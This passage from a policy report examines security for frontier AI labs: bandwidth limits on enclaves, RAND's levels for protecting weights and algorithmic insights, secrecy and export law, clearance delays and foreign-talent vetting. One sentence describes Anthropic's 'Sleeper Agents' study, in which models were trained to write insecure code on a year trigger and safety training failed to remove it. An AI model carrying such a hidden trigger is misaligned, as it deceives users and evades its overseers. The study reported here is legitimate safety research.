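Part of the disagreement may be about how much data a lab needs to send out. English text takes about six bytes a word, so 100 kilobytes a second is about 17,000 words a second. If an AI agent writes 40 words a second, the link could carry the output of about 400 agents, enough for 100 researchers running four each. That would be tight for a large lab, but it could support more agents by keeping their long chains of reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues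 also suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

The limit does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason for the guards and the two-person rule. It also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, since someone could send out a kilobyte of code in a hundredth of a second.

### A private standard, not classification

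A lab that met every requirement of the SL5 Standard would be a heavily secured private company, and none of its work would be classified. Its chief security officer or a site manager would certify its buildings, and it would vet its own staff instead of using government clearances.

This is quicker than waiting for the government, but the person who certifies the building works for the company that wants to use it. Nevo's argument that labs have reasons to spend too little on security also applies here. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

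The standard also lacks the force of criminal law, so a lab has only ordinary remedies against leakers, such as contracts and trade-secret law. Some useful tools, including the strongest encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies, are reserved for the government and its contractors.

Classifying a lab's work would not by itself bring it to Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart and colleagues think even the SCIF rules may need updating for AI data centers. A classified program meant to stop the same attackers as SL5 would need most of the same engineering, so gaps in that engineering are a problem for the government's options too.

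### Where the labs stood in late 2026

No frontier lab is close to Level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that gives one analyst's estimate rather than an audit, put the labs at roughly Level 3. It credited Anthropic with some progress towards Level 4, including a rule that only approved programs may run and a limit on outgoing data. Level 4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforced it through its network. There was less public information about OpenAI.

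Known lapses suggest that even Level 3 may overstate the developers' security. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, a group of unauthorized users reportedly reached the model through access the company had given a contractor.

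None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of weights, and none seems to have required a state's resources. The April breach is the most revealing, because RAND's Level 3 already requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the lab.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's Level 4. The company has also started to test more extreme measures. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan from February for a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The aim was to learn how the company's main work would run under these conditions and how much productivity would fall.

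In May Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them and listed the controls it would need, and that it planned to deploy isolated systems for running models "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security these systems would need, and it gave no figure for lost productivity. The prototypes are good evidence that a lab can isolate some of its work sooner than Anthropic had expected, but not that it could keep out a state, which would also attack the building and the staff.

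Much of what the SL5 Standard requires already exists. Governments have built soundproof rooms and shielded enclosures for decades, and labs can buy encryption devices and sign their code today. The largest gap is in chip security. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host processor for some of their memory protection, and that the security features of commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks. RAND proposed an alternative, a tamperproof device that could run a large model without releasing the weights, but no working version was known at the time. Reliable screening for poisoned data is still a research problem, and it is uncertain whether any long-distance link could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

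A lab can put up a building faster by spending more, but it depends on chip makers for the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop and must go into a chip's design before manufacturing begins. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

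## Keeping ideas secret in a field that publishes

A lab could keep its model weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead. Its methods for building the next model could leak through code, meeting notes or the researchers who remember them, and rivals can learn a good deal just by seeing what the current model can do.

### Weights, insights and the knowledge that something works

Algorithmic insights lack the protection that model weights get from their size and from sitting on guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that one training recipe may exist as code, as documentation and as developers' knowledge. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. The most valuable ideas are not reliably harder to steal than the rest. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the attention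 mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A lab may also want to hide the fact that something is possible, since knowing that an approach works gives a rival a reason to spend money on it. How well a lab can hide this depends on what outsiders can observe. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, but anyone who used a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, could see that the approach worked. Guards and vetting cannot hide what users can see, so the lab would have to keep the model from its customers. A lab that announced it had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but withheld its methods, would still reveal that such methods exist.

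A halt in publishing can be just as revealing. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations recounted how G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched American and British journals in early 1942 for work on nuclear fission and found nothing. Fermi, Szilard, Teller and other leading physicists were no longer appearing in the journals, because American scientists had agreed in 1940 to stop publishing anything that might help Germany. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Moscow was also learning about the Allied work from its spies.

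A secret AI program would be less likely to alert rivals by ceasing to publish, since the labs already publish little about their best methods. Moving a few hundred well-known researchers to a guarded site would still be hard to hide.

### RAND's five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 of these from RAND's study of model weights. Most of the six they added work because people can see, hear and repeat an idea. A spy might coax an idea out of a researcher over dinner at a conference, or read a screen over someone's shoulder.

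The five levels cover the same five classes of attackers as RAND's levels for weights, and each adds to the weight protections at the same level. The main tool is compartments, which limit how many people know a whole method. To show how they work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a lab with a secret recipe for training models cheaply. Dr. Chen, who works on training data at the lab, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data mixtures.

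| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the new measures | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices | The full recipe, which any employee can read |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures | A summary from the other team's leader, after her manager asks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Codenamed compartments, separate nondisclosure agreements, no personal devices | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel |
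| 4 | Most standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work, reporting of relationships | The same summary, once two people approve it, with a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked |
| 5 | Most top-priority state operations | Vetting like that for a clearance, isolated buildings, possibly living quarters on site | A summary on a drive, from people whose names she does not know |

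Levels 1 and 2 are mostly basic good practice, and many labs may already meet them. Staff would start to notice the restrictions at Level 3, and Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organization works. Protecting ideas is a heavier burden than protecting weights because researchers spend so much of their day working with ideas.

Dr. Chen's case is also fairly easy, because she knows what to ask and which team has the answer. Compartments do more damage when nobody knows that two pieces of work are connected, as with the researcher whose colleague on another team had tried her idea in the spring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that Level 5's rule against working in more than one top compartment is particularly hard on AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas.

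AI agents make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can read the whole code base may suggest one compartment's methods to someone in another, without anyone breaking a rule. Level 4 bans assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, but a lab would presumably also need separate agents for each compartment, and would lose some of the benefit of an agent with access to everything.

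The experts agreed that compartments were essential and that people were the main risk, but they disagreed about physical measures. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential for defending against states. More generally, neither side denied the cost of the strictest measures or the need for them. They disagreed about whether the ideas were worth protecting this way, which depends on how much an idea would help a thief and how long it would stay secret without those measures.

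### Can a tenfold gain pass in ten minutes?

Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that someone can pass on the idea behind a tenfold gain in efficiency in a ten-minute conversation. If so, searching bags and capping outgoing data will not do much good, because a researcher could reveal the idea while talking to someone in a bar.

The ten-minute figure is plausible. RAND's workshop participants thought major ideas could leak in casual conversation, and RAND's notes give a 30-minute call as an example of how someone might share an insight.

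The tenfold gain has less support. Harris and Harris do not name a single insight of that size, and they say their example of a stolen method cutting a $10 billion training effort to $1 billion is hypothetical. Their public evidence is DeepSeek's V3 model, which needed three techniques to pass tenfold. If the three contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each made training about 2.15 times as efficient, since 2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15 is roughly 10.

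The field's average pace also suggests that tenfold insights are rare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, close to Aschenbrenner's, that the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, so one insight of that size would equal more than two years of the whole field's progress. Such insights are possible because progress is uneven, but they can't happen often.

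Explaining a method is also much quicker than making it work. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who heard a method explained but lacked chips, data and good engineers would gain little from it, though they could sell it to someone better equipped.

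A more defensible claim is that ten minutes can be enough to pass on an idea that doubles efficiency, if the listener already has a capable lab. Such an idea is worth about eight months of progress at the average pace. China has several capable labs, so even this weaker claim supports strong protection for the best ideas.

### What labs publish and how fast rivals catch up

AI companies built much of the field in public, through papers their rivals could read for free. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. In 2020 an OpenAI paper set out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computing, data and size. DeepMind published a correction in 2022, showing that many large models had been trained on too little data.

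The leading American labs have since become far more guarded. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. The labs still publish much of their safety research, along with test results and descriptions of their products. For its "Sleeper Agents" paper, for example, Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the year in the prompt changed, and reported that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. DeepSeek has been more open, publishing its models' weights and many of its methods. A secret American program could read DeepSeek's papers without publishing its own work, but every other lab could read them too.

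A lab that stops publishing can still lose ideas when its staff leave. Four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's scaling-laws paper helped found Anthropic the following year. California, home to most of the American frontier labs, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Nondisclosure agreements still apply, but a researcher who changes jobs cannot forget which experiments failed, and may not realize that this knowledge is a secret. RAND's experts rated former employees as a route that even amateur spies could use. Ideas also spread through gossip. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about unreleased training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

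Rivals can also work out a method for themselves. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method and weights. DeepSeek may have moved faster by copying the outputs of other companies' models, but the example still shows that a lab's lead may be short once customers can see that an idea works. At the average pace of algorithmic progress, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 40% more computing power.

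An idea can stay secret longer when outsiders do not know it exists. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method and its existence secret. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found essentially the same method in 1977 without any leak. Strict secrecy protected the idea for about four years, in a field with very few public researchers. AI has far more public researchers, and they now have AI agents to help them search.

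These are single cases rather than averages, and the range is wide. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. A Level 5 compartment makes little sense for an idea that rivals will soon find. The strongest candidates are methods that leave no trace in the product and that few other people are looking for, but a lab may not know which ideas qualify until many of its employees have discussed them.

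### Which laws could keep private research secret

A company can choose to adopt any of RAND's levels. A government would find it harder to impose secrecy, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order would let officials classify work that a lab did under a government contract, but not an idea that the lab developed with its own money.

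Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing, making or using them is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. The same goes for information about producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy. This "born secret" rule applies even to people who have never seen a classified document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

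Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule may already cover some AI models. A model's answer explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may be an illegal disclosure, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. If a company releases weights that contain such information, the weights might be born secret, because the company could no longer filter what users extract. If the model stays on the company's servers behind a filter, perhaps only its answers would be born secret.

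The section of the U.S. Code titled *Communication of Restricted Data* covers anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", in a document, photograph, plan, model (presumably a physical one) or other form. But to convict, prosecutors must show that the person meant to injure the United States or had reason to believe that someone would use the information to do so.

None of this covers a better way to train a model. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI methods born secret, and those methods would be hard to define. Bomb design is a narrow subject with few innocent uses, but a ban on disclosing more efficient training methods would cover a good part of computer science.

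The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has no such limit on subject. If the head of a defense agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that even a ship paint would deserve such an order, because the application would reveal how to make the paint. The number of orders in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958, then ranged from about 4,100 to 5,100 over the next two decades.

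Secrecy orders can also stay in force after the reason for them has gone. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975. Inventors have a right to compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real" after finding only 29 claims since 1945.

The government could already use this act against an AI invention, but only if the inventor applied for a patent. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not file an application for the Patent Office to seal. The Army took the same approach in 1937, when it decided that two inventions by its codebreaker William Friedman were too important to patent.

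Export controls are the most flexible option. They can require a license before a company shares unpublished technical knowledge abroad, or with a foreign person inside the United States. The Commerce Department can add a technology to its control list by regulation, so it could cover many AI methods without a new law. However, the rules generally exempt published information. They could stop a lab from sending its training recipe to a foreign partner, but they give the government little power over a researcher who posts the recipe publicly.

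### Free speech and the fight over cryptography

The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid publication. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Since then, the government has had to show something close to direct, immediate and irreparable harm to get such an order.

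That case also showed why judges distrust official claims. According to an account that the House committee reprinted, the government's most damaging example was a decoded North Vietnamese message, which it brought to an appeals judge in several sealed envelopes inside a locked briefcase. A Washington Post reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

The government did better in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that nobody had publicly put the ideas together before. A federal judge blocked publication. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

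The *Progressive* case is weak support for classifying AI research. Zhang and Henderson note that it does not bind other courts. It also concerned a weapon whose effects nobody disputed and a statute Congress had written specifically for nuclear secrets. An official trying to stop a paper on training methods would have neither advantage. The government would have a stronger case against a paper explaining how to make a model design a pathogen than against one that only showed how to make training cheaper.

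The First Amendment may protect model weights less than it protects papers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that it covers source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas, but that judges can also consider what the code does. People don't read billions of weights to exchange ideas, so a court might treat weights more like a machine than an essay. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. If lower courts follow this reasoning, the government will have the most legal power over weights and the least over ideas, even though labs can physically guard weights but not ideas.

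The closest precedent for AI is probably the dispute over academic cryptography. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA) because its work depended on reading other countries' messages. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and learned of no directive covering research, and one of the officials said they would have to get a law passed.

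The NSA used its existing powers, with poor results. In 1978 it obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, then dropped the order after publicity. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published. When Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the MIT method, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant, the foundation offered to fund only the part that did not interest the NSA. Inman then called to offer NSA funding. Adleman said he would not take it, fearing the agency might later classify his work.

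Inman admitted in 1979 that the government's legal means of controlling private cryptography were "sparse". Justice Department lawyers had raised constitutional objections to using arms-export rules against such research, though lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed. After a nine-month inquiry, the House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born secret.

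The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1981, a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, though Davida, a member of the group, dissented. AI labs would be easier to persuade in some respects than professors who had to publish to keep their jobs. The labs are few, they already keep their best methods from competitors, and a contract that gave them government help could also place their research under classification. But such a contract would not bind a university team or a company in Hangzhou that found the same method on its own.

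## Who could be cleared

If a frontier lab classified its research, everyone who worked on it would need a clearance. American citizens would typically wait about eight months for one. Non-citizens normally cannot get one, and much of the field's talent comes from abroad.

### From application to access

A person can get a clearance only if an agency or a company with classified work sponsors them for a job that requires one. The company must first obtain a facility clearance, which requires disclosing its foreign ownership and its agreements with foreign persons. According to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on contractor security, one question on the disclosure form is so broad that companies spend months answering it. A frontier lab with foreign investors and customers around the world would have more to disclose than a maker of aircraft parts.

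A Top Secret clearance then takes three steps. ClearanceJobs reported the average times for contractors' employees that officials gave in September 2026:

1. Initiation takes 20 days. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and finances, and gives her fingerprints.
2. The investigation takes 97 days. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check records and interview the applicant and people who know her.
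3. Adjudication takes 126 days. Other officials decide whether to trust her, weighing matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble.

The total wait averages 243 days across all cases, or 197 for a Secret clearance. Officials used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for late 2025 on that basis, so comparing 227 with 243 does not show whether the wait has grown.

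Adjudication takes longest partly because the investigators sped up. Between the end of September 2025 and February 2026, contractors' Top Secret cases under investigation fell from 12,300 to 4,900, while those awaiting a decision rose from 1,600 to 3,000.

The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants the Q clearance, its equivalent of Top Secret, through the same steps. The department makes the decision but relies on another agency for the investigation, according to ClearanceJobs (2018). The wait was 385 days in early 2018. NISPPAC's charts for 2025 include monthly averages of 153 and 187 days, again excluding the slowest tenth. These figures are approximate because GAO, Congress's audit office, has found errors in official clearance times, including the Energy Department's.

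The government-wide wait for the category that includes Top Secret fell from 205 to 148 days in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The target is 75 days. The improvement may not last, because DCSA's backlog of investigations is growing again. The report puts the backlog at 121,000 cases, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which may count more types of case, gives more than 152,000, up from 98,000 in January.

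Clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably 98% of the time, the director of the office that hears contractors' appeals told NISPPAC. That figure covers only people who were willing to apply and whom an employer chose to sponsor. A lab's staff might do worse, particularly those with close family in China.

People with a clearance still need a separate nomination and briefing to enter a compartment. Officials publish no average time for this, but contractors told NISPPAC that the process for sensitive compartmented information had been inefficient for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program cut the time by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost work, so the waits had evidently been long.

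Moving between programs can cause another delay. The government now checks records on cleared people continuously, and an unresolved alert about an arrest or a debt, for example, can stop someone from joining a new program. ExecutiveGov reported that this had happened to contractors' employees. Such delays would be a particular nuisance at an AI lab, where researchers change projects often.

The one faster route is a preliminary decision, which agencies can make after a few basic checks. This takes about 24 days for the most sensitive category of jobs. About 80% of the people agencies vet start work this way, but that figure covers every kind of federal job, including many that involve no secrets. A preliminary decision would not by itself get a researcher into a compartment.

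### Who counts as foreign

Debates about AI and security often treat four groups as one. Foreign-born people were born outside the United States, and foreign-educated people took a degree outside it. Non-citizens do not hold US citizenship. "Foreign person" is a term from export law, and it leaves out permanent residents and protected people such as refugees. Four imaginary researchers show how much the difference matters:

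| Researcher | Foreign-born | Foreign-educated | Non-citizen | Foreign person | Eligible for Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Ohio, doctorate from Oxford | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Born in Shanghai, educated in the US, now a US citizen | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Born and educated in India, US permanent resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Born and educated in France, on a US work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

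*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the legal and national security site Just Security, explains that under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to the permanent resident, so her lab can show controlled source code to her as freely as to the Ohioan. When the Commerce Department briefly cut foreign persons off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order did not cover permanent residents.

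Classification would exclude her from the work, because DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance. A lab that had planned for export controls might assume she could stay on the project, then lose her when the work became classified.

A permanent resident can normally apply for citizenship after five years. Someone who got a green card in 2026 could apply in 2031, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5. Someone still on a work visa would take longer.

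### What the workforce figures measure

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Just Security, CSET found that as of July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

This estimate is not the share of researchers that a classified program would lose. All four researchers in the table belong to the 70%, and two of them could get a clearance. The estimate also isn't limited to frontier labs, and it is more than three years old.

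MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where AI researchers study and work, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The conferences draw authors worldwide, including many who work in China, so this figure is weak evidence of who works at OpenAI or Anthropic. A first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality. Just Security reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, but those institutions include universities as well as labs, and some of the researchers have presumably become US citizens.

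Harris and Harris come closest to addressing who could be cleared. They write that a "large fraction" of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, none of whom could normally get a clearance, but they don't give a number. A lab researcher also told them of a running joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", meaning that China was probably spying on everything it did, not that its staff were Chinese.

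The evidence shows that the excluded group is large enough to matter, but not whether it is a quarter of a lab's researchers or three quarters.

### A lab with 1,000 researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and engineers whose work is about to become Top Secret. Suppose also that one in ten of the citizens already has a current Top Secret clearance, which is probably generous, and that officials refuse 2% of the rest. Since nobody knows the share of citizens, the table tries three:

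| Share of citizens | Could start almost at once | Would wait about eight months | Refused, out of those waiting | Excluded as non-citizens | Cleared in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 270 | 5 | 700 | 295 |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 9 | 500 | 491 |
| 70% | 70 | 630 | 13 | 300 | 687 |

Even in the best case, 93% of the staff could not work on the project on the first day, and nearly a third never could. The other 7% would still need access to the right compartments and a room accredited for the work. Contractors told NISPPAC that one backlogged office was taking 12 to 18 months to accredit facilities.

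The wait for clearances is easier to fix than the exclusion of people who cannot be cleared. An eight-month wait would be a serious loss if everyone sat idle, because the field has historically halved the computing needed for a given result in about that time. To avoid this, the government could start clearing citizens while the lab's work was still unclassified, then classify it once enough of them were ready. It could also move AI researchers to the front of the queue, though neither step would change the number of people excluded.

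Several labs applying at once would strain the clearance system. If three labs each sponsored 3,000 citizens, the 9,000 new cases would more than double DCSA's queue of contractor Top Secret cases, which stood at about 7,900 in February 2026. The Energy Department decided 9,265 new Top Secret-level cases for contractors in all of 2025, so at that pace it would need nearly a year to process the labs' cases.

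### Ways around the citizenship rule

The government can make an exception for non-citizens with rare skills by granting a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance. It covers one program, ends when that program ends, and goes no higher than Secret. STIG Viewer (2025), a site that reproduces Defense Department security requirements, lists three further conditions: no suitable citizen is available, investigators have completed a full background check before the person gets access, and the information is cleared for release to the person's own country.

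This could help a British or Canadian engineer who works on the cooling of a secret data center. It would not help a Chinese researcher, because the United States would be very unlikely to approve releasing the information to China. It also would not help anyone whose work involved the weights of a leading model, if officials classified those weights as Top Secret.

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified technology use technology control plans. A plan sets out which employees may see what, and how the company will screen staff, secure its rooms and computers, train people and check its own compliance. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt such plans and log the prompts and outputs of their internal models. An aerospace company can log who opened which file, but that would not be enough for a lab because an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file,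 for example when an employee tests whether it can help design a weapon.

If a foreign person's job involves controlled technology, the lab may need an export license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay off the controlled work until the license arrives. Nationals of partner countries can often use an exception. Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, and under the separate rules for military technology, the policy is to deny them licenses. Just Security suggests keeping them only from work meant to draw weapons information from a model, not from the models altogether.

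A lab could run such a system now with little effect on most of its foreign staff. But control plans and licenses deal only with export law. Neither lets a non-citizen see a training method once the government has classified it.

A more direct solution would be to change the rule. The citizenship requirement for clearances comes mainly from an executive order, so a president could relax it for AI. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, did not become an American citizen until 1944. But a president who had just classified AI research to keep it from China would find it awkward to let Chinese nationals work on it.

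### Private vetting and its legal limits

The SL5 Standard avoids the citizenship rule because it is private. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job at a lab into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's questionnaire. At the third level, people must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and people who know her, and require advance notice of travel. Custodians of the weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

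The permanent resident from India could in principle reach any of these levels, and so could the Frenchman, subject to export controls. This is a big advantage over clearances, but a company's checks are weaker than the government's. A company cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. An applicant who lies on a company's form also mainly risks dismissal, while lying on the government's form is a federal crime.

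Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but doubt that it is enough against the attackers they have in mind. In a later version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* adds a second path in which the government does the vetting, which would give stronger assurance but might need new legal authority. A national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 also includes government help with vetting. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* does not settle how to vet non-citizens to an equivalent standard, which a private system would have to do well.

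State law makes it harder for labs to vet their staff. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. These rules are a sensible protection against false rumors in most jobs, but in counterintelligence they could reveal to a spy what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

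Just Security proposes two remedies. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation, or Congress could override the state procedures for a short list of AI jobs. Either would probably work, but under the first, an employee might lose her job over an accusation she never sees. Contractors facing the loss of a clearance have better protection. In one year, government lawyers reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons for denying or revoking clearances and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors. A private system without such review would presumably make mistakes at least as often, and nobody would catch them.

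Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer generally may not refuse to hire a permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A private lab therefore could not adopt the government's citizenship rule on its own.

### Weighing spies against lost researchers

RAND's experts thought a determined state would probably manage to plant an employee. China also has more influence over people whose parents or savings are there, so it would be naive to ignore nationality when choosing who guards the weights.

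But citizenship is a poor test on its own. Harris and Harris warn that China also uses US citizens with family or financial ties to the mainland, whom a citizenship rule would not exclude. The rule also wouldn't stop citizens who spy out of conviction or for money. Theodore Hall, who passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, was born in New York.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of the lab's 1,000 researchers are Chinese nationals and that five of the 1,000 are spies, three of them Chinese nationals. Excluding all the Chinese nationals would remove three spies and 297 honest researchers. Either of the two remaining spies could still steal the training recipe. The exclusion looks worthwhile only if nearly all the spies are in the excluded group or if the lab can easily replace the people it loses.

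Screening by ethnicity is worse. An American whose grandparents came from Guangdong may have no contact with China. A lab learns nothing useful from her ancestry, and if it distrusts her for it, her colleagues will see that their loyalty is in doubt too. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics failed. It acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias against people with ties to China.

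Just Security would look at each person's contacts and conduct instead. Its model is a provision in military export rules that lets some companies screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business ties there. This is fairer and probably more accurate, but it takes more work, and a well-trained spy will have been careful to avoid those signs.

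Excluding people also creates a security risk. Researchers who have to leave a project still remember its methods, and China runs recruitment programs for people like them. Just Security predicts that exclusion will push researchers towards foreign competitors, but doesn't estimate how many would go. Most might prefer a university or an open American company, but a few would be enough to carry the best ideas to a rival.

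How many researchers a clearance requirement would exclude depends on what the lab is protecting. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the model weights, and any frontier lab could find that many citizens and have them cleared within a year. Algorithmic insights are spread across the whole research staff, so requiring clearances for everyone who knows them would exclude hundreds of the people who produced them.

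## Whether AI researchers would accept secrecy

Researchers who could get a clearance might still turn down the job. They could object to building weapons, to having the military as a client at all, to giving up publishing, or to letting security officers look into their private lives. A researcher may have only some of these objections. For example, an engineer might be glad to defend the Navy's networks but refuse a polygraph.

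Some kinds of secrecy would provoke more of these objections than others:

| Objection | Private lab at Security Level 5 | Classified government program |
|---|---|---|
| Building weapons | Arises only if the lab takes weapons contracts | Likely, since the government would choose the uses |
| Any military client | Arises only if the lab sells to the military | Hard to avoid |
| No publication | Partly familiar, since labs already withhold their best methods | Stricter, with criminal penalties for disclosure |
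| Personal monitoring | New for most staff, with the employer in charge | New for most staff, with the government in charge |

### What surveys have found

The most detailed survey on defense work is more than six years old. For the CSET study *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in spring 2020 and got 160 replies. Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on Defense Department-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

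Each respondent also read about one imaginary contract and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 18 (86%) were willing. Of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, eight (42%) were willing. These groups are small, and because only 4% of those invited responded, people with strong views about the military may be overrepresented or underrepresented.

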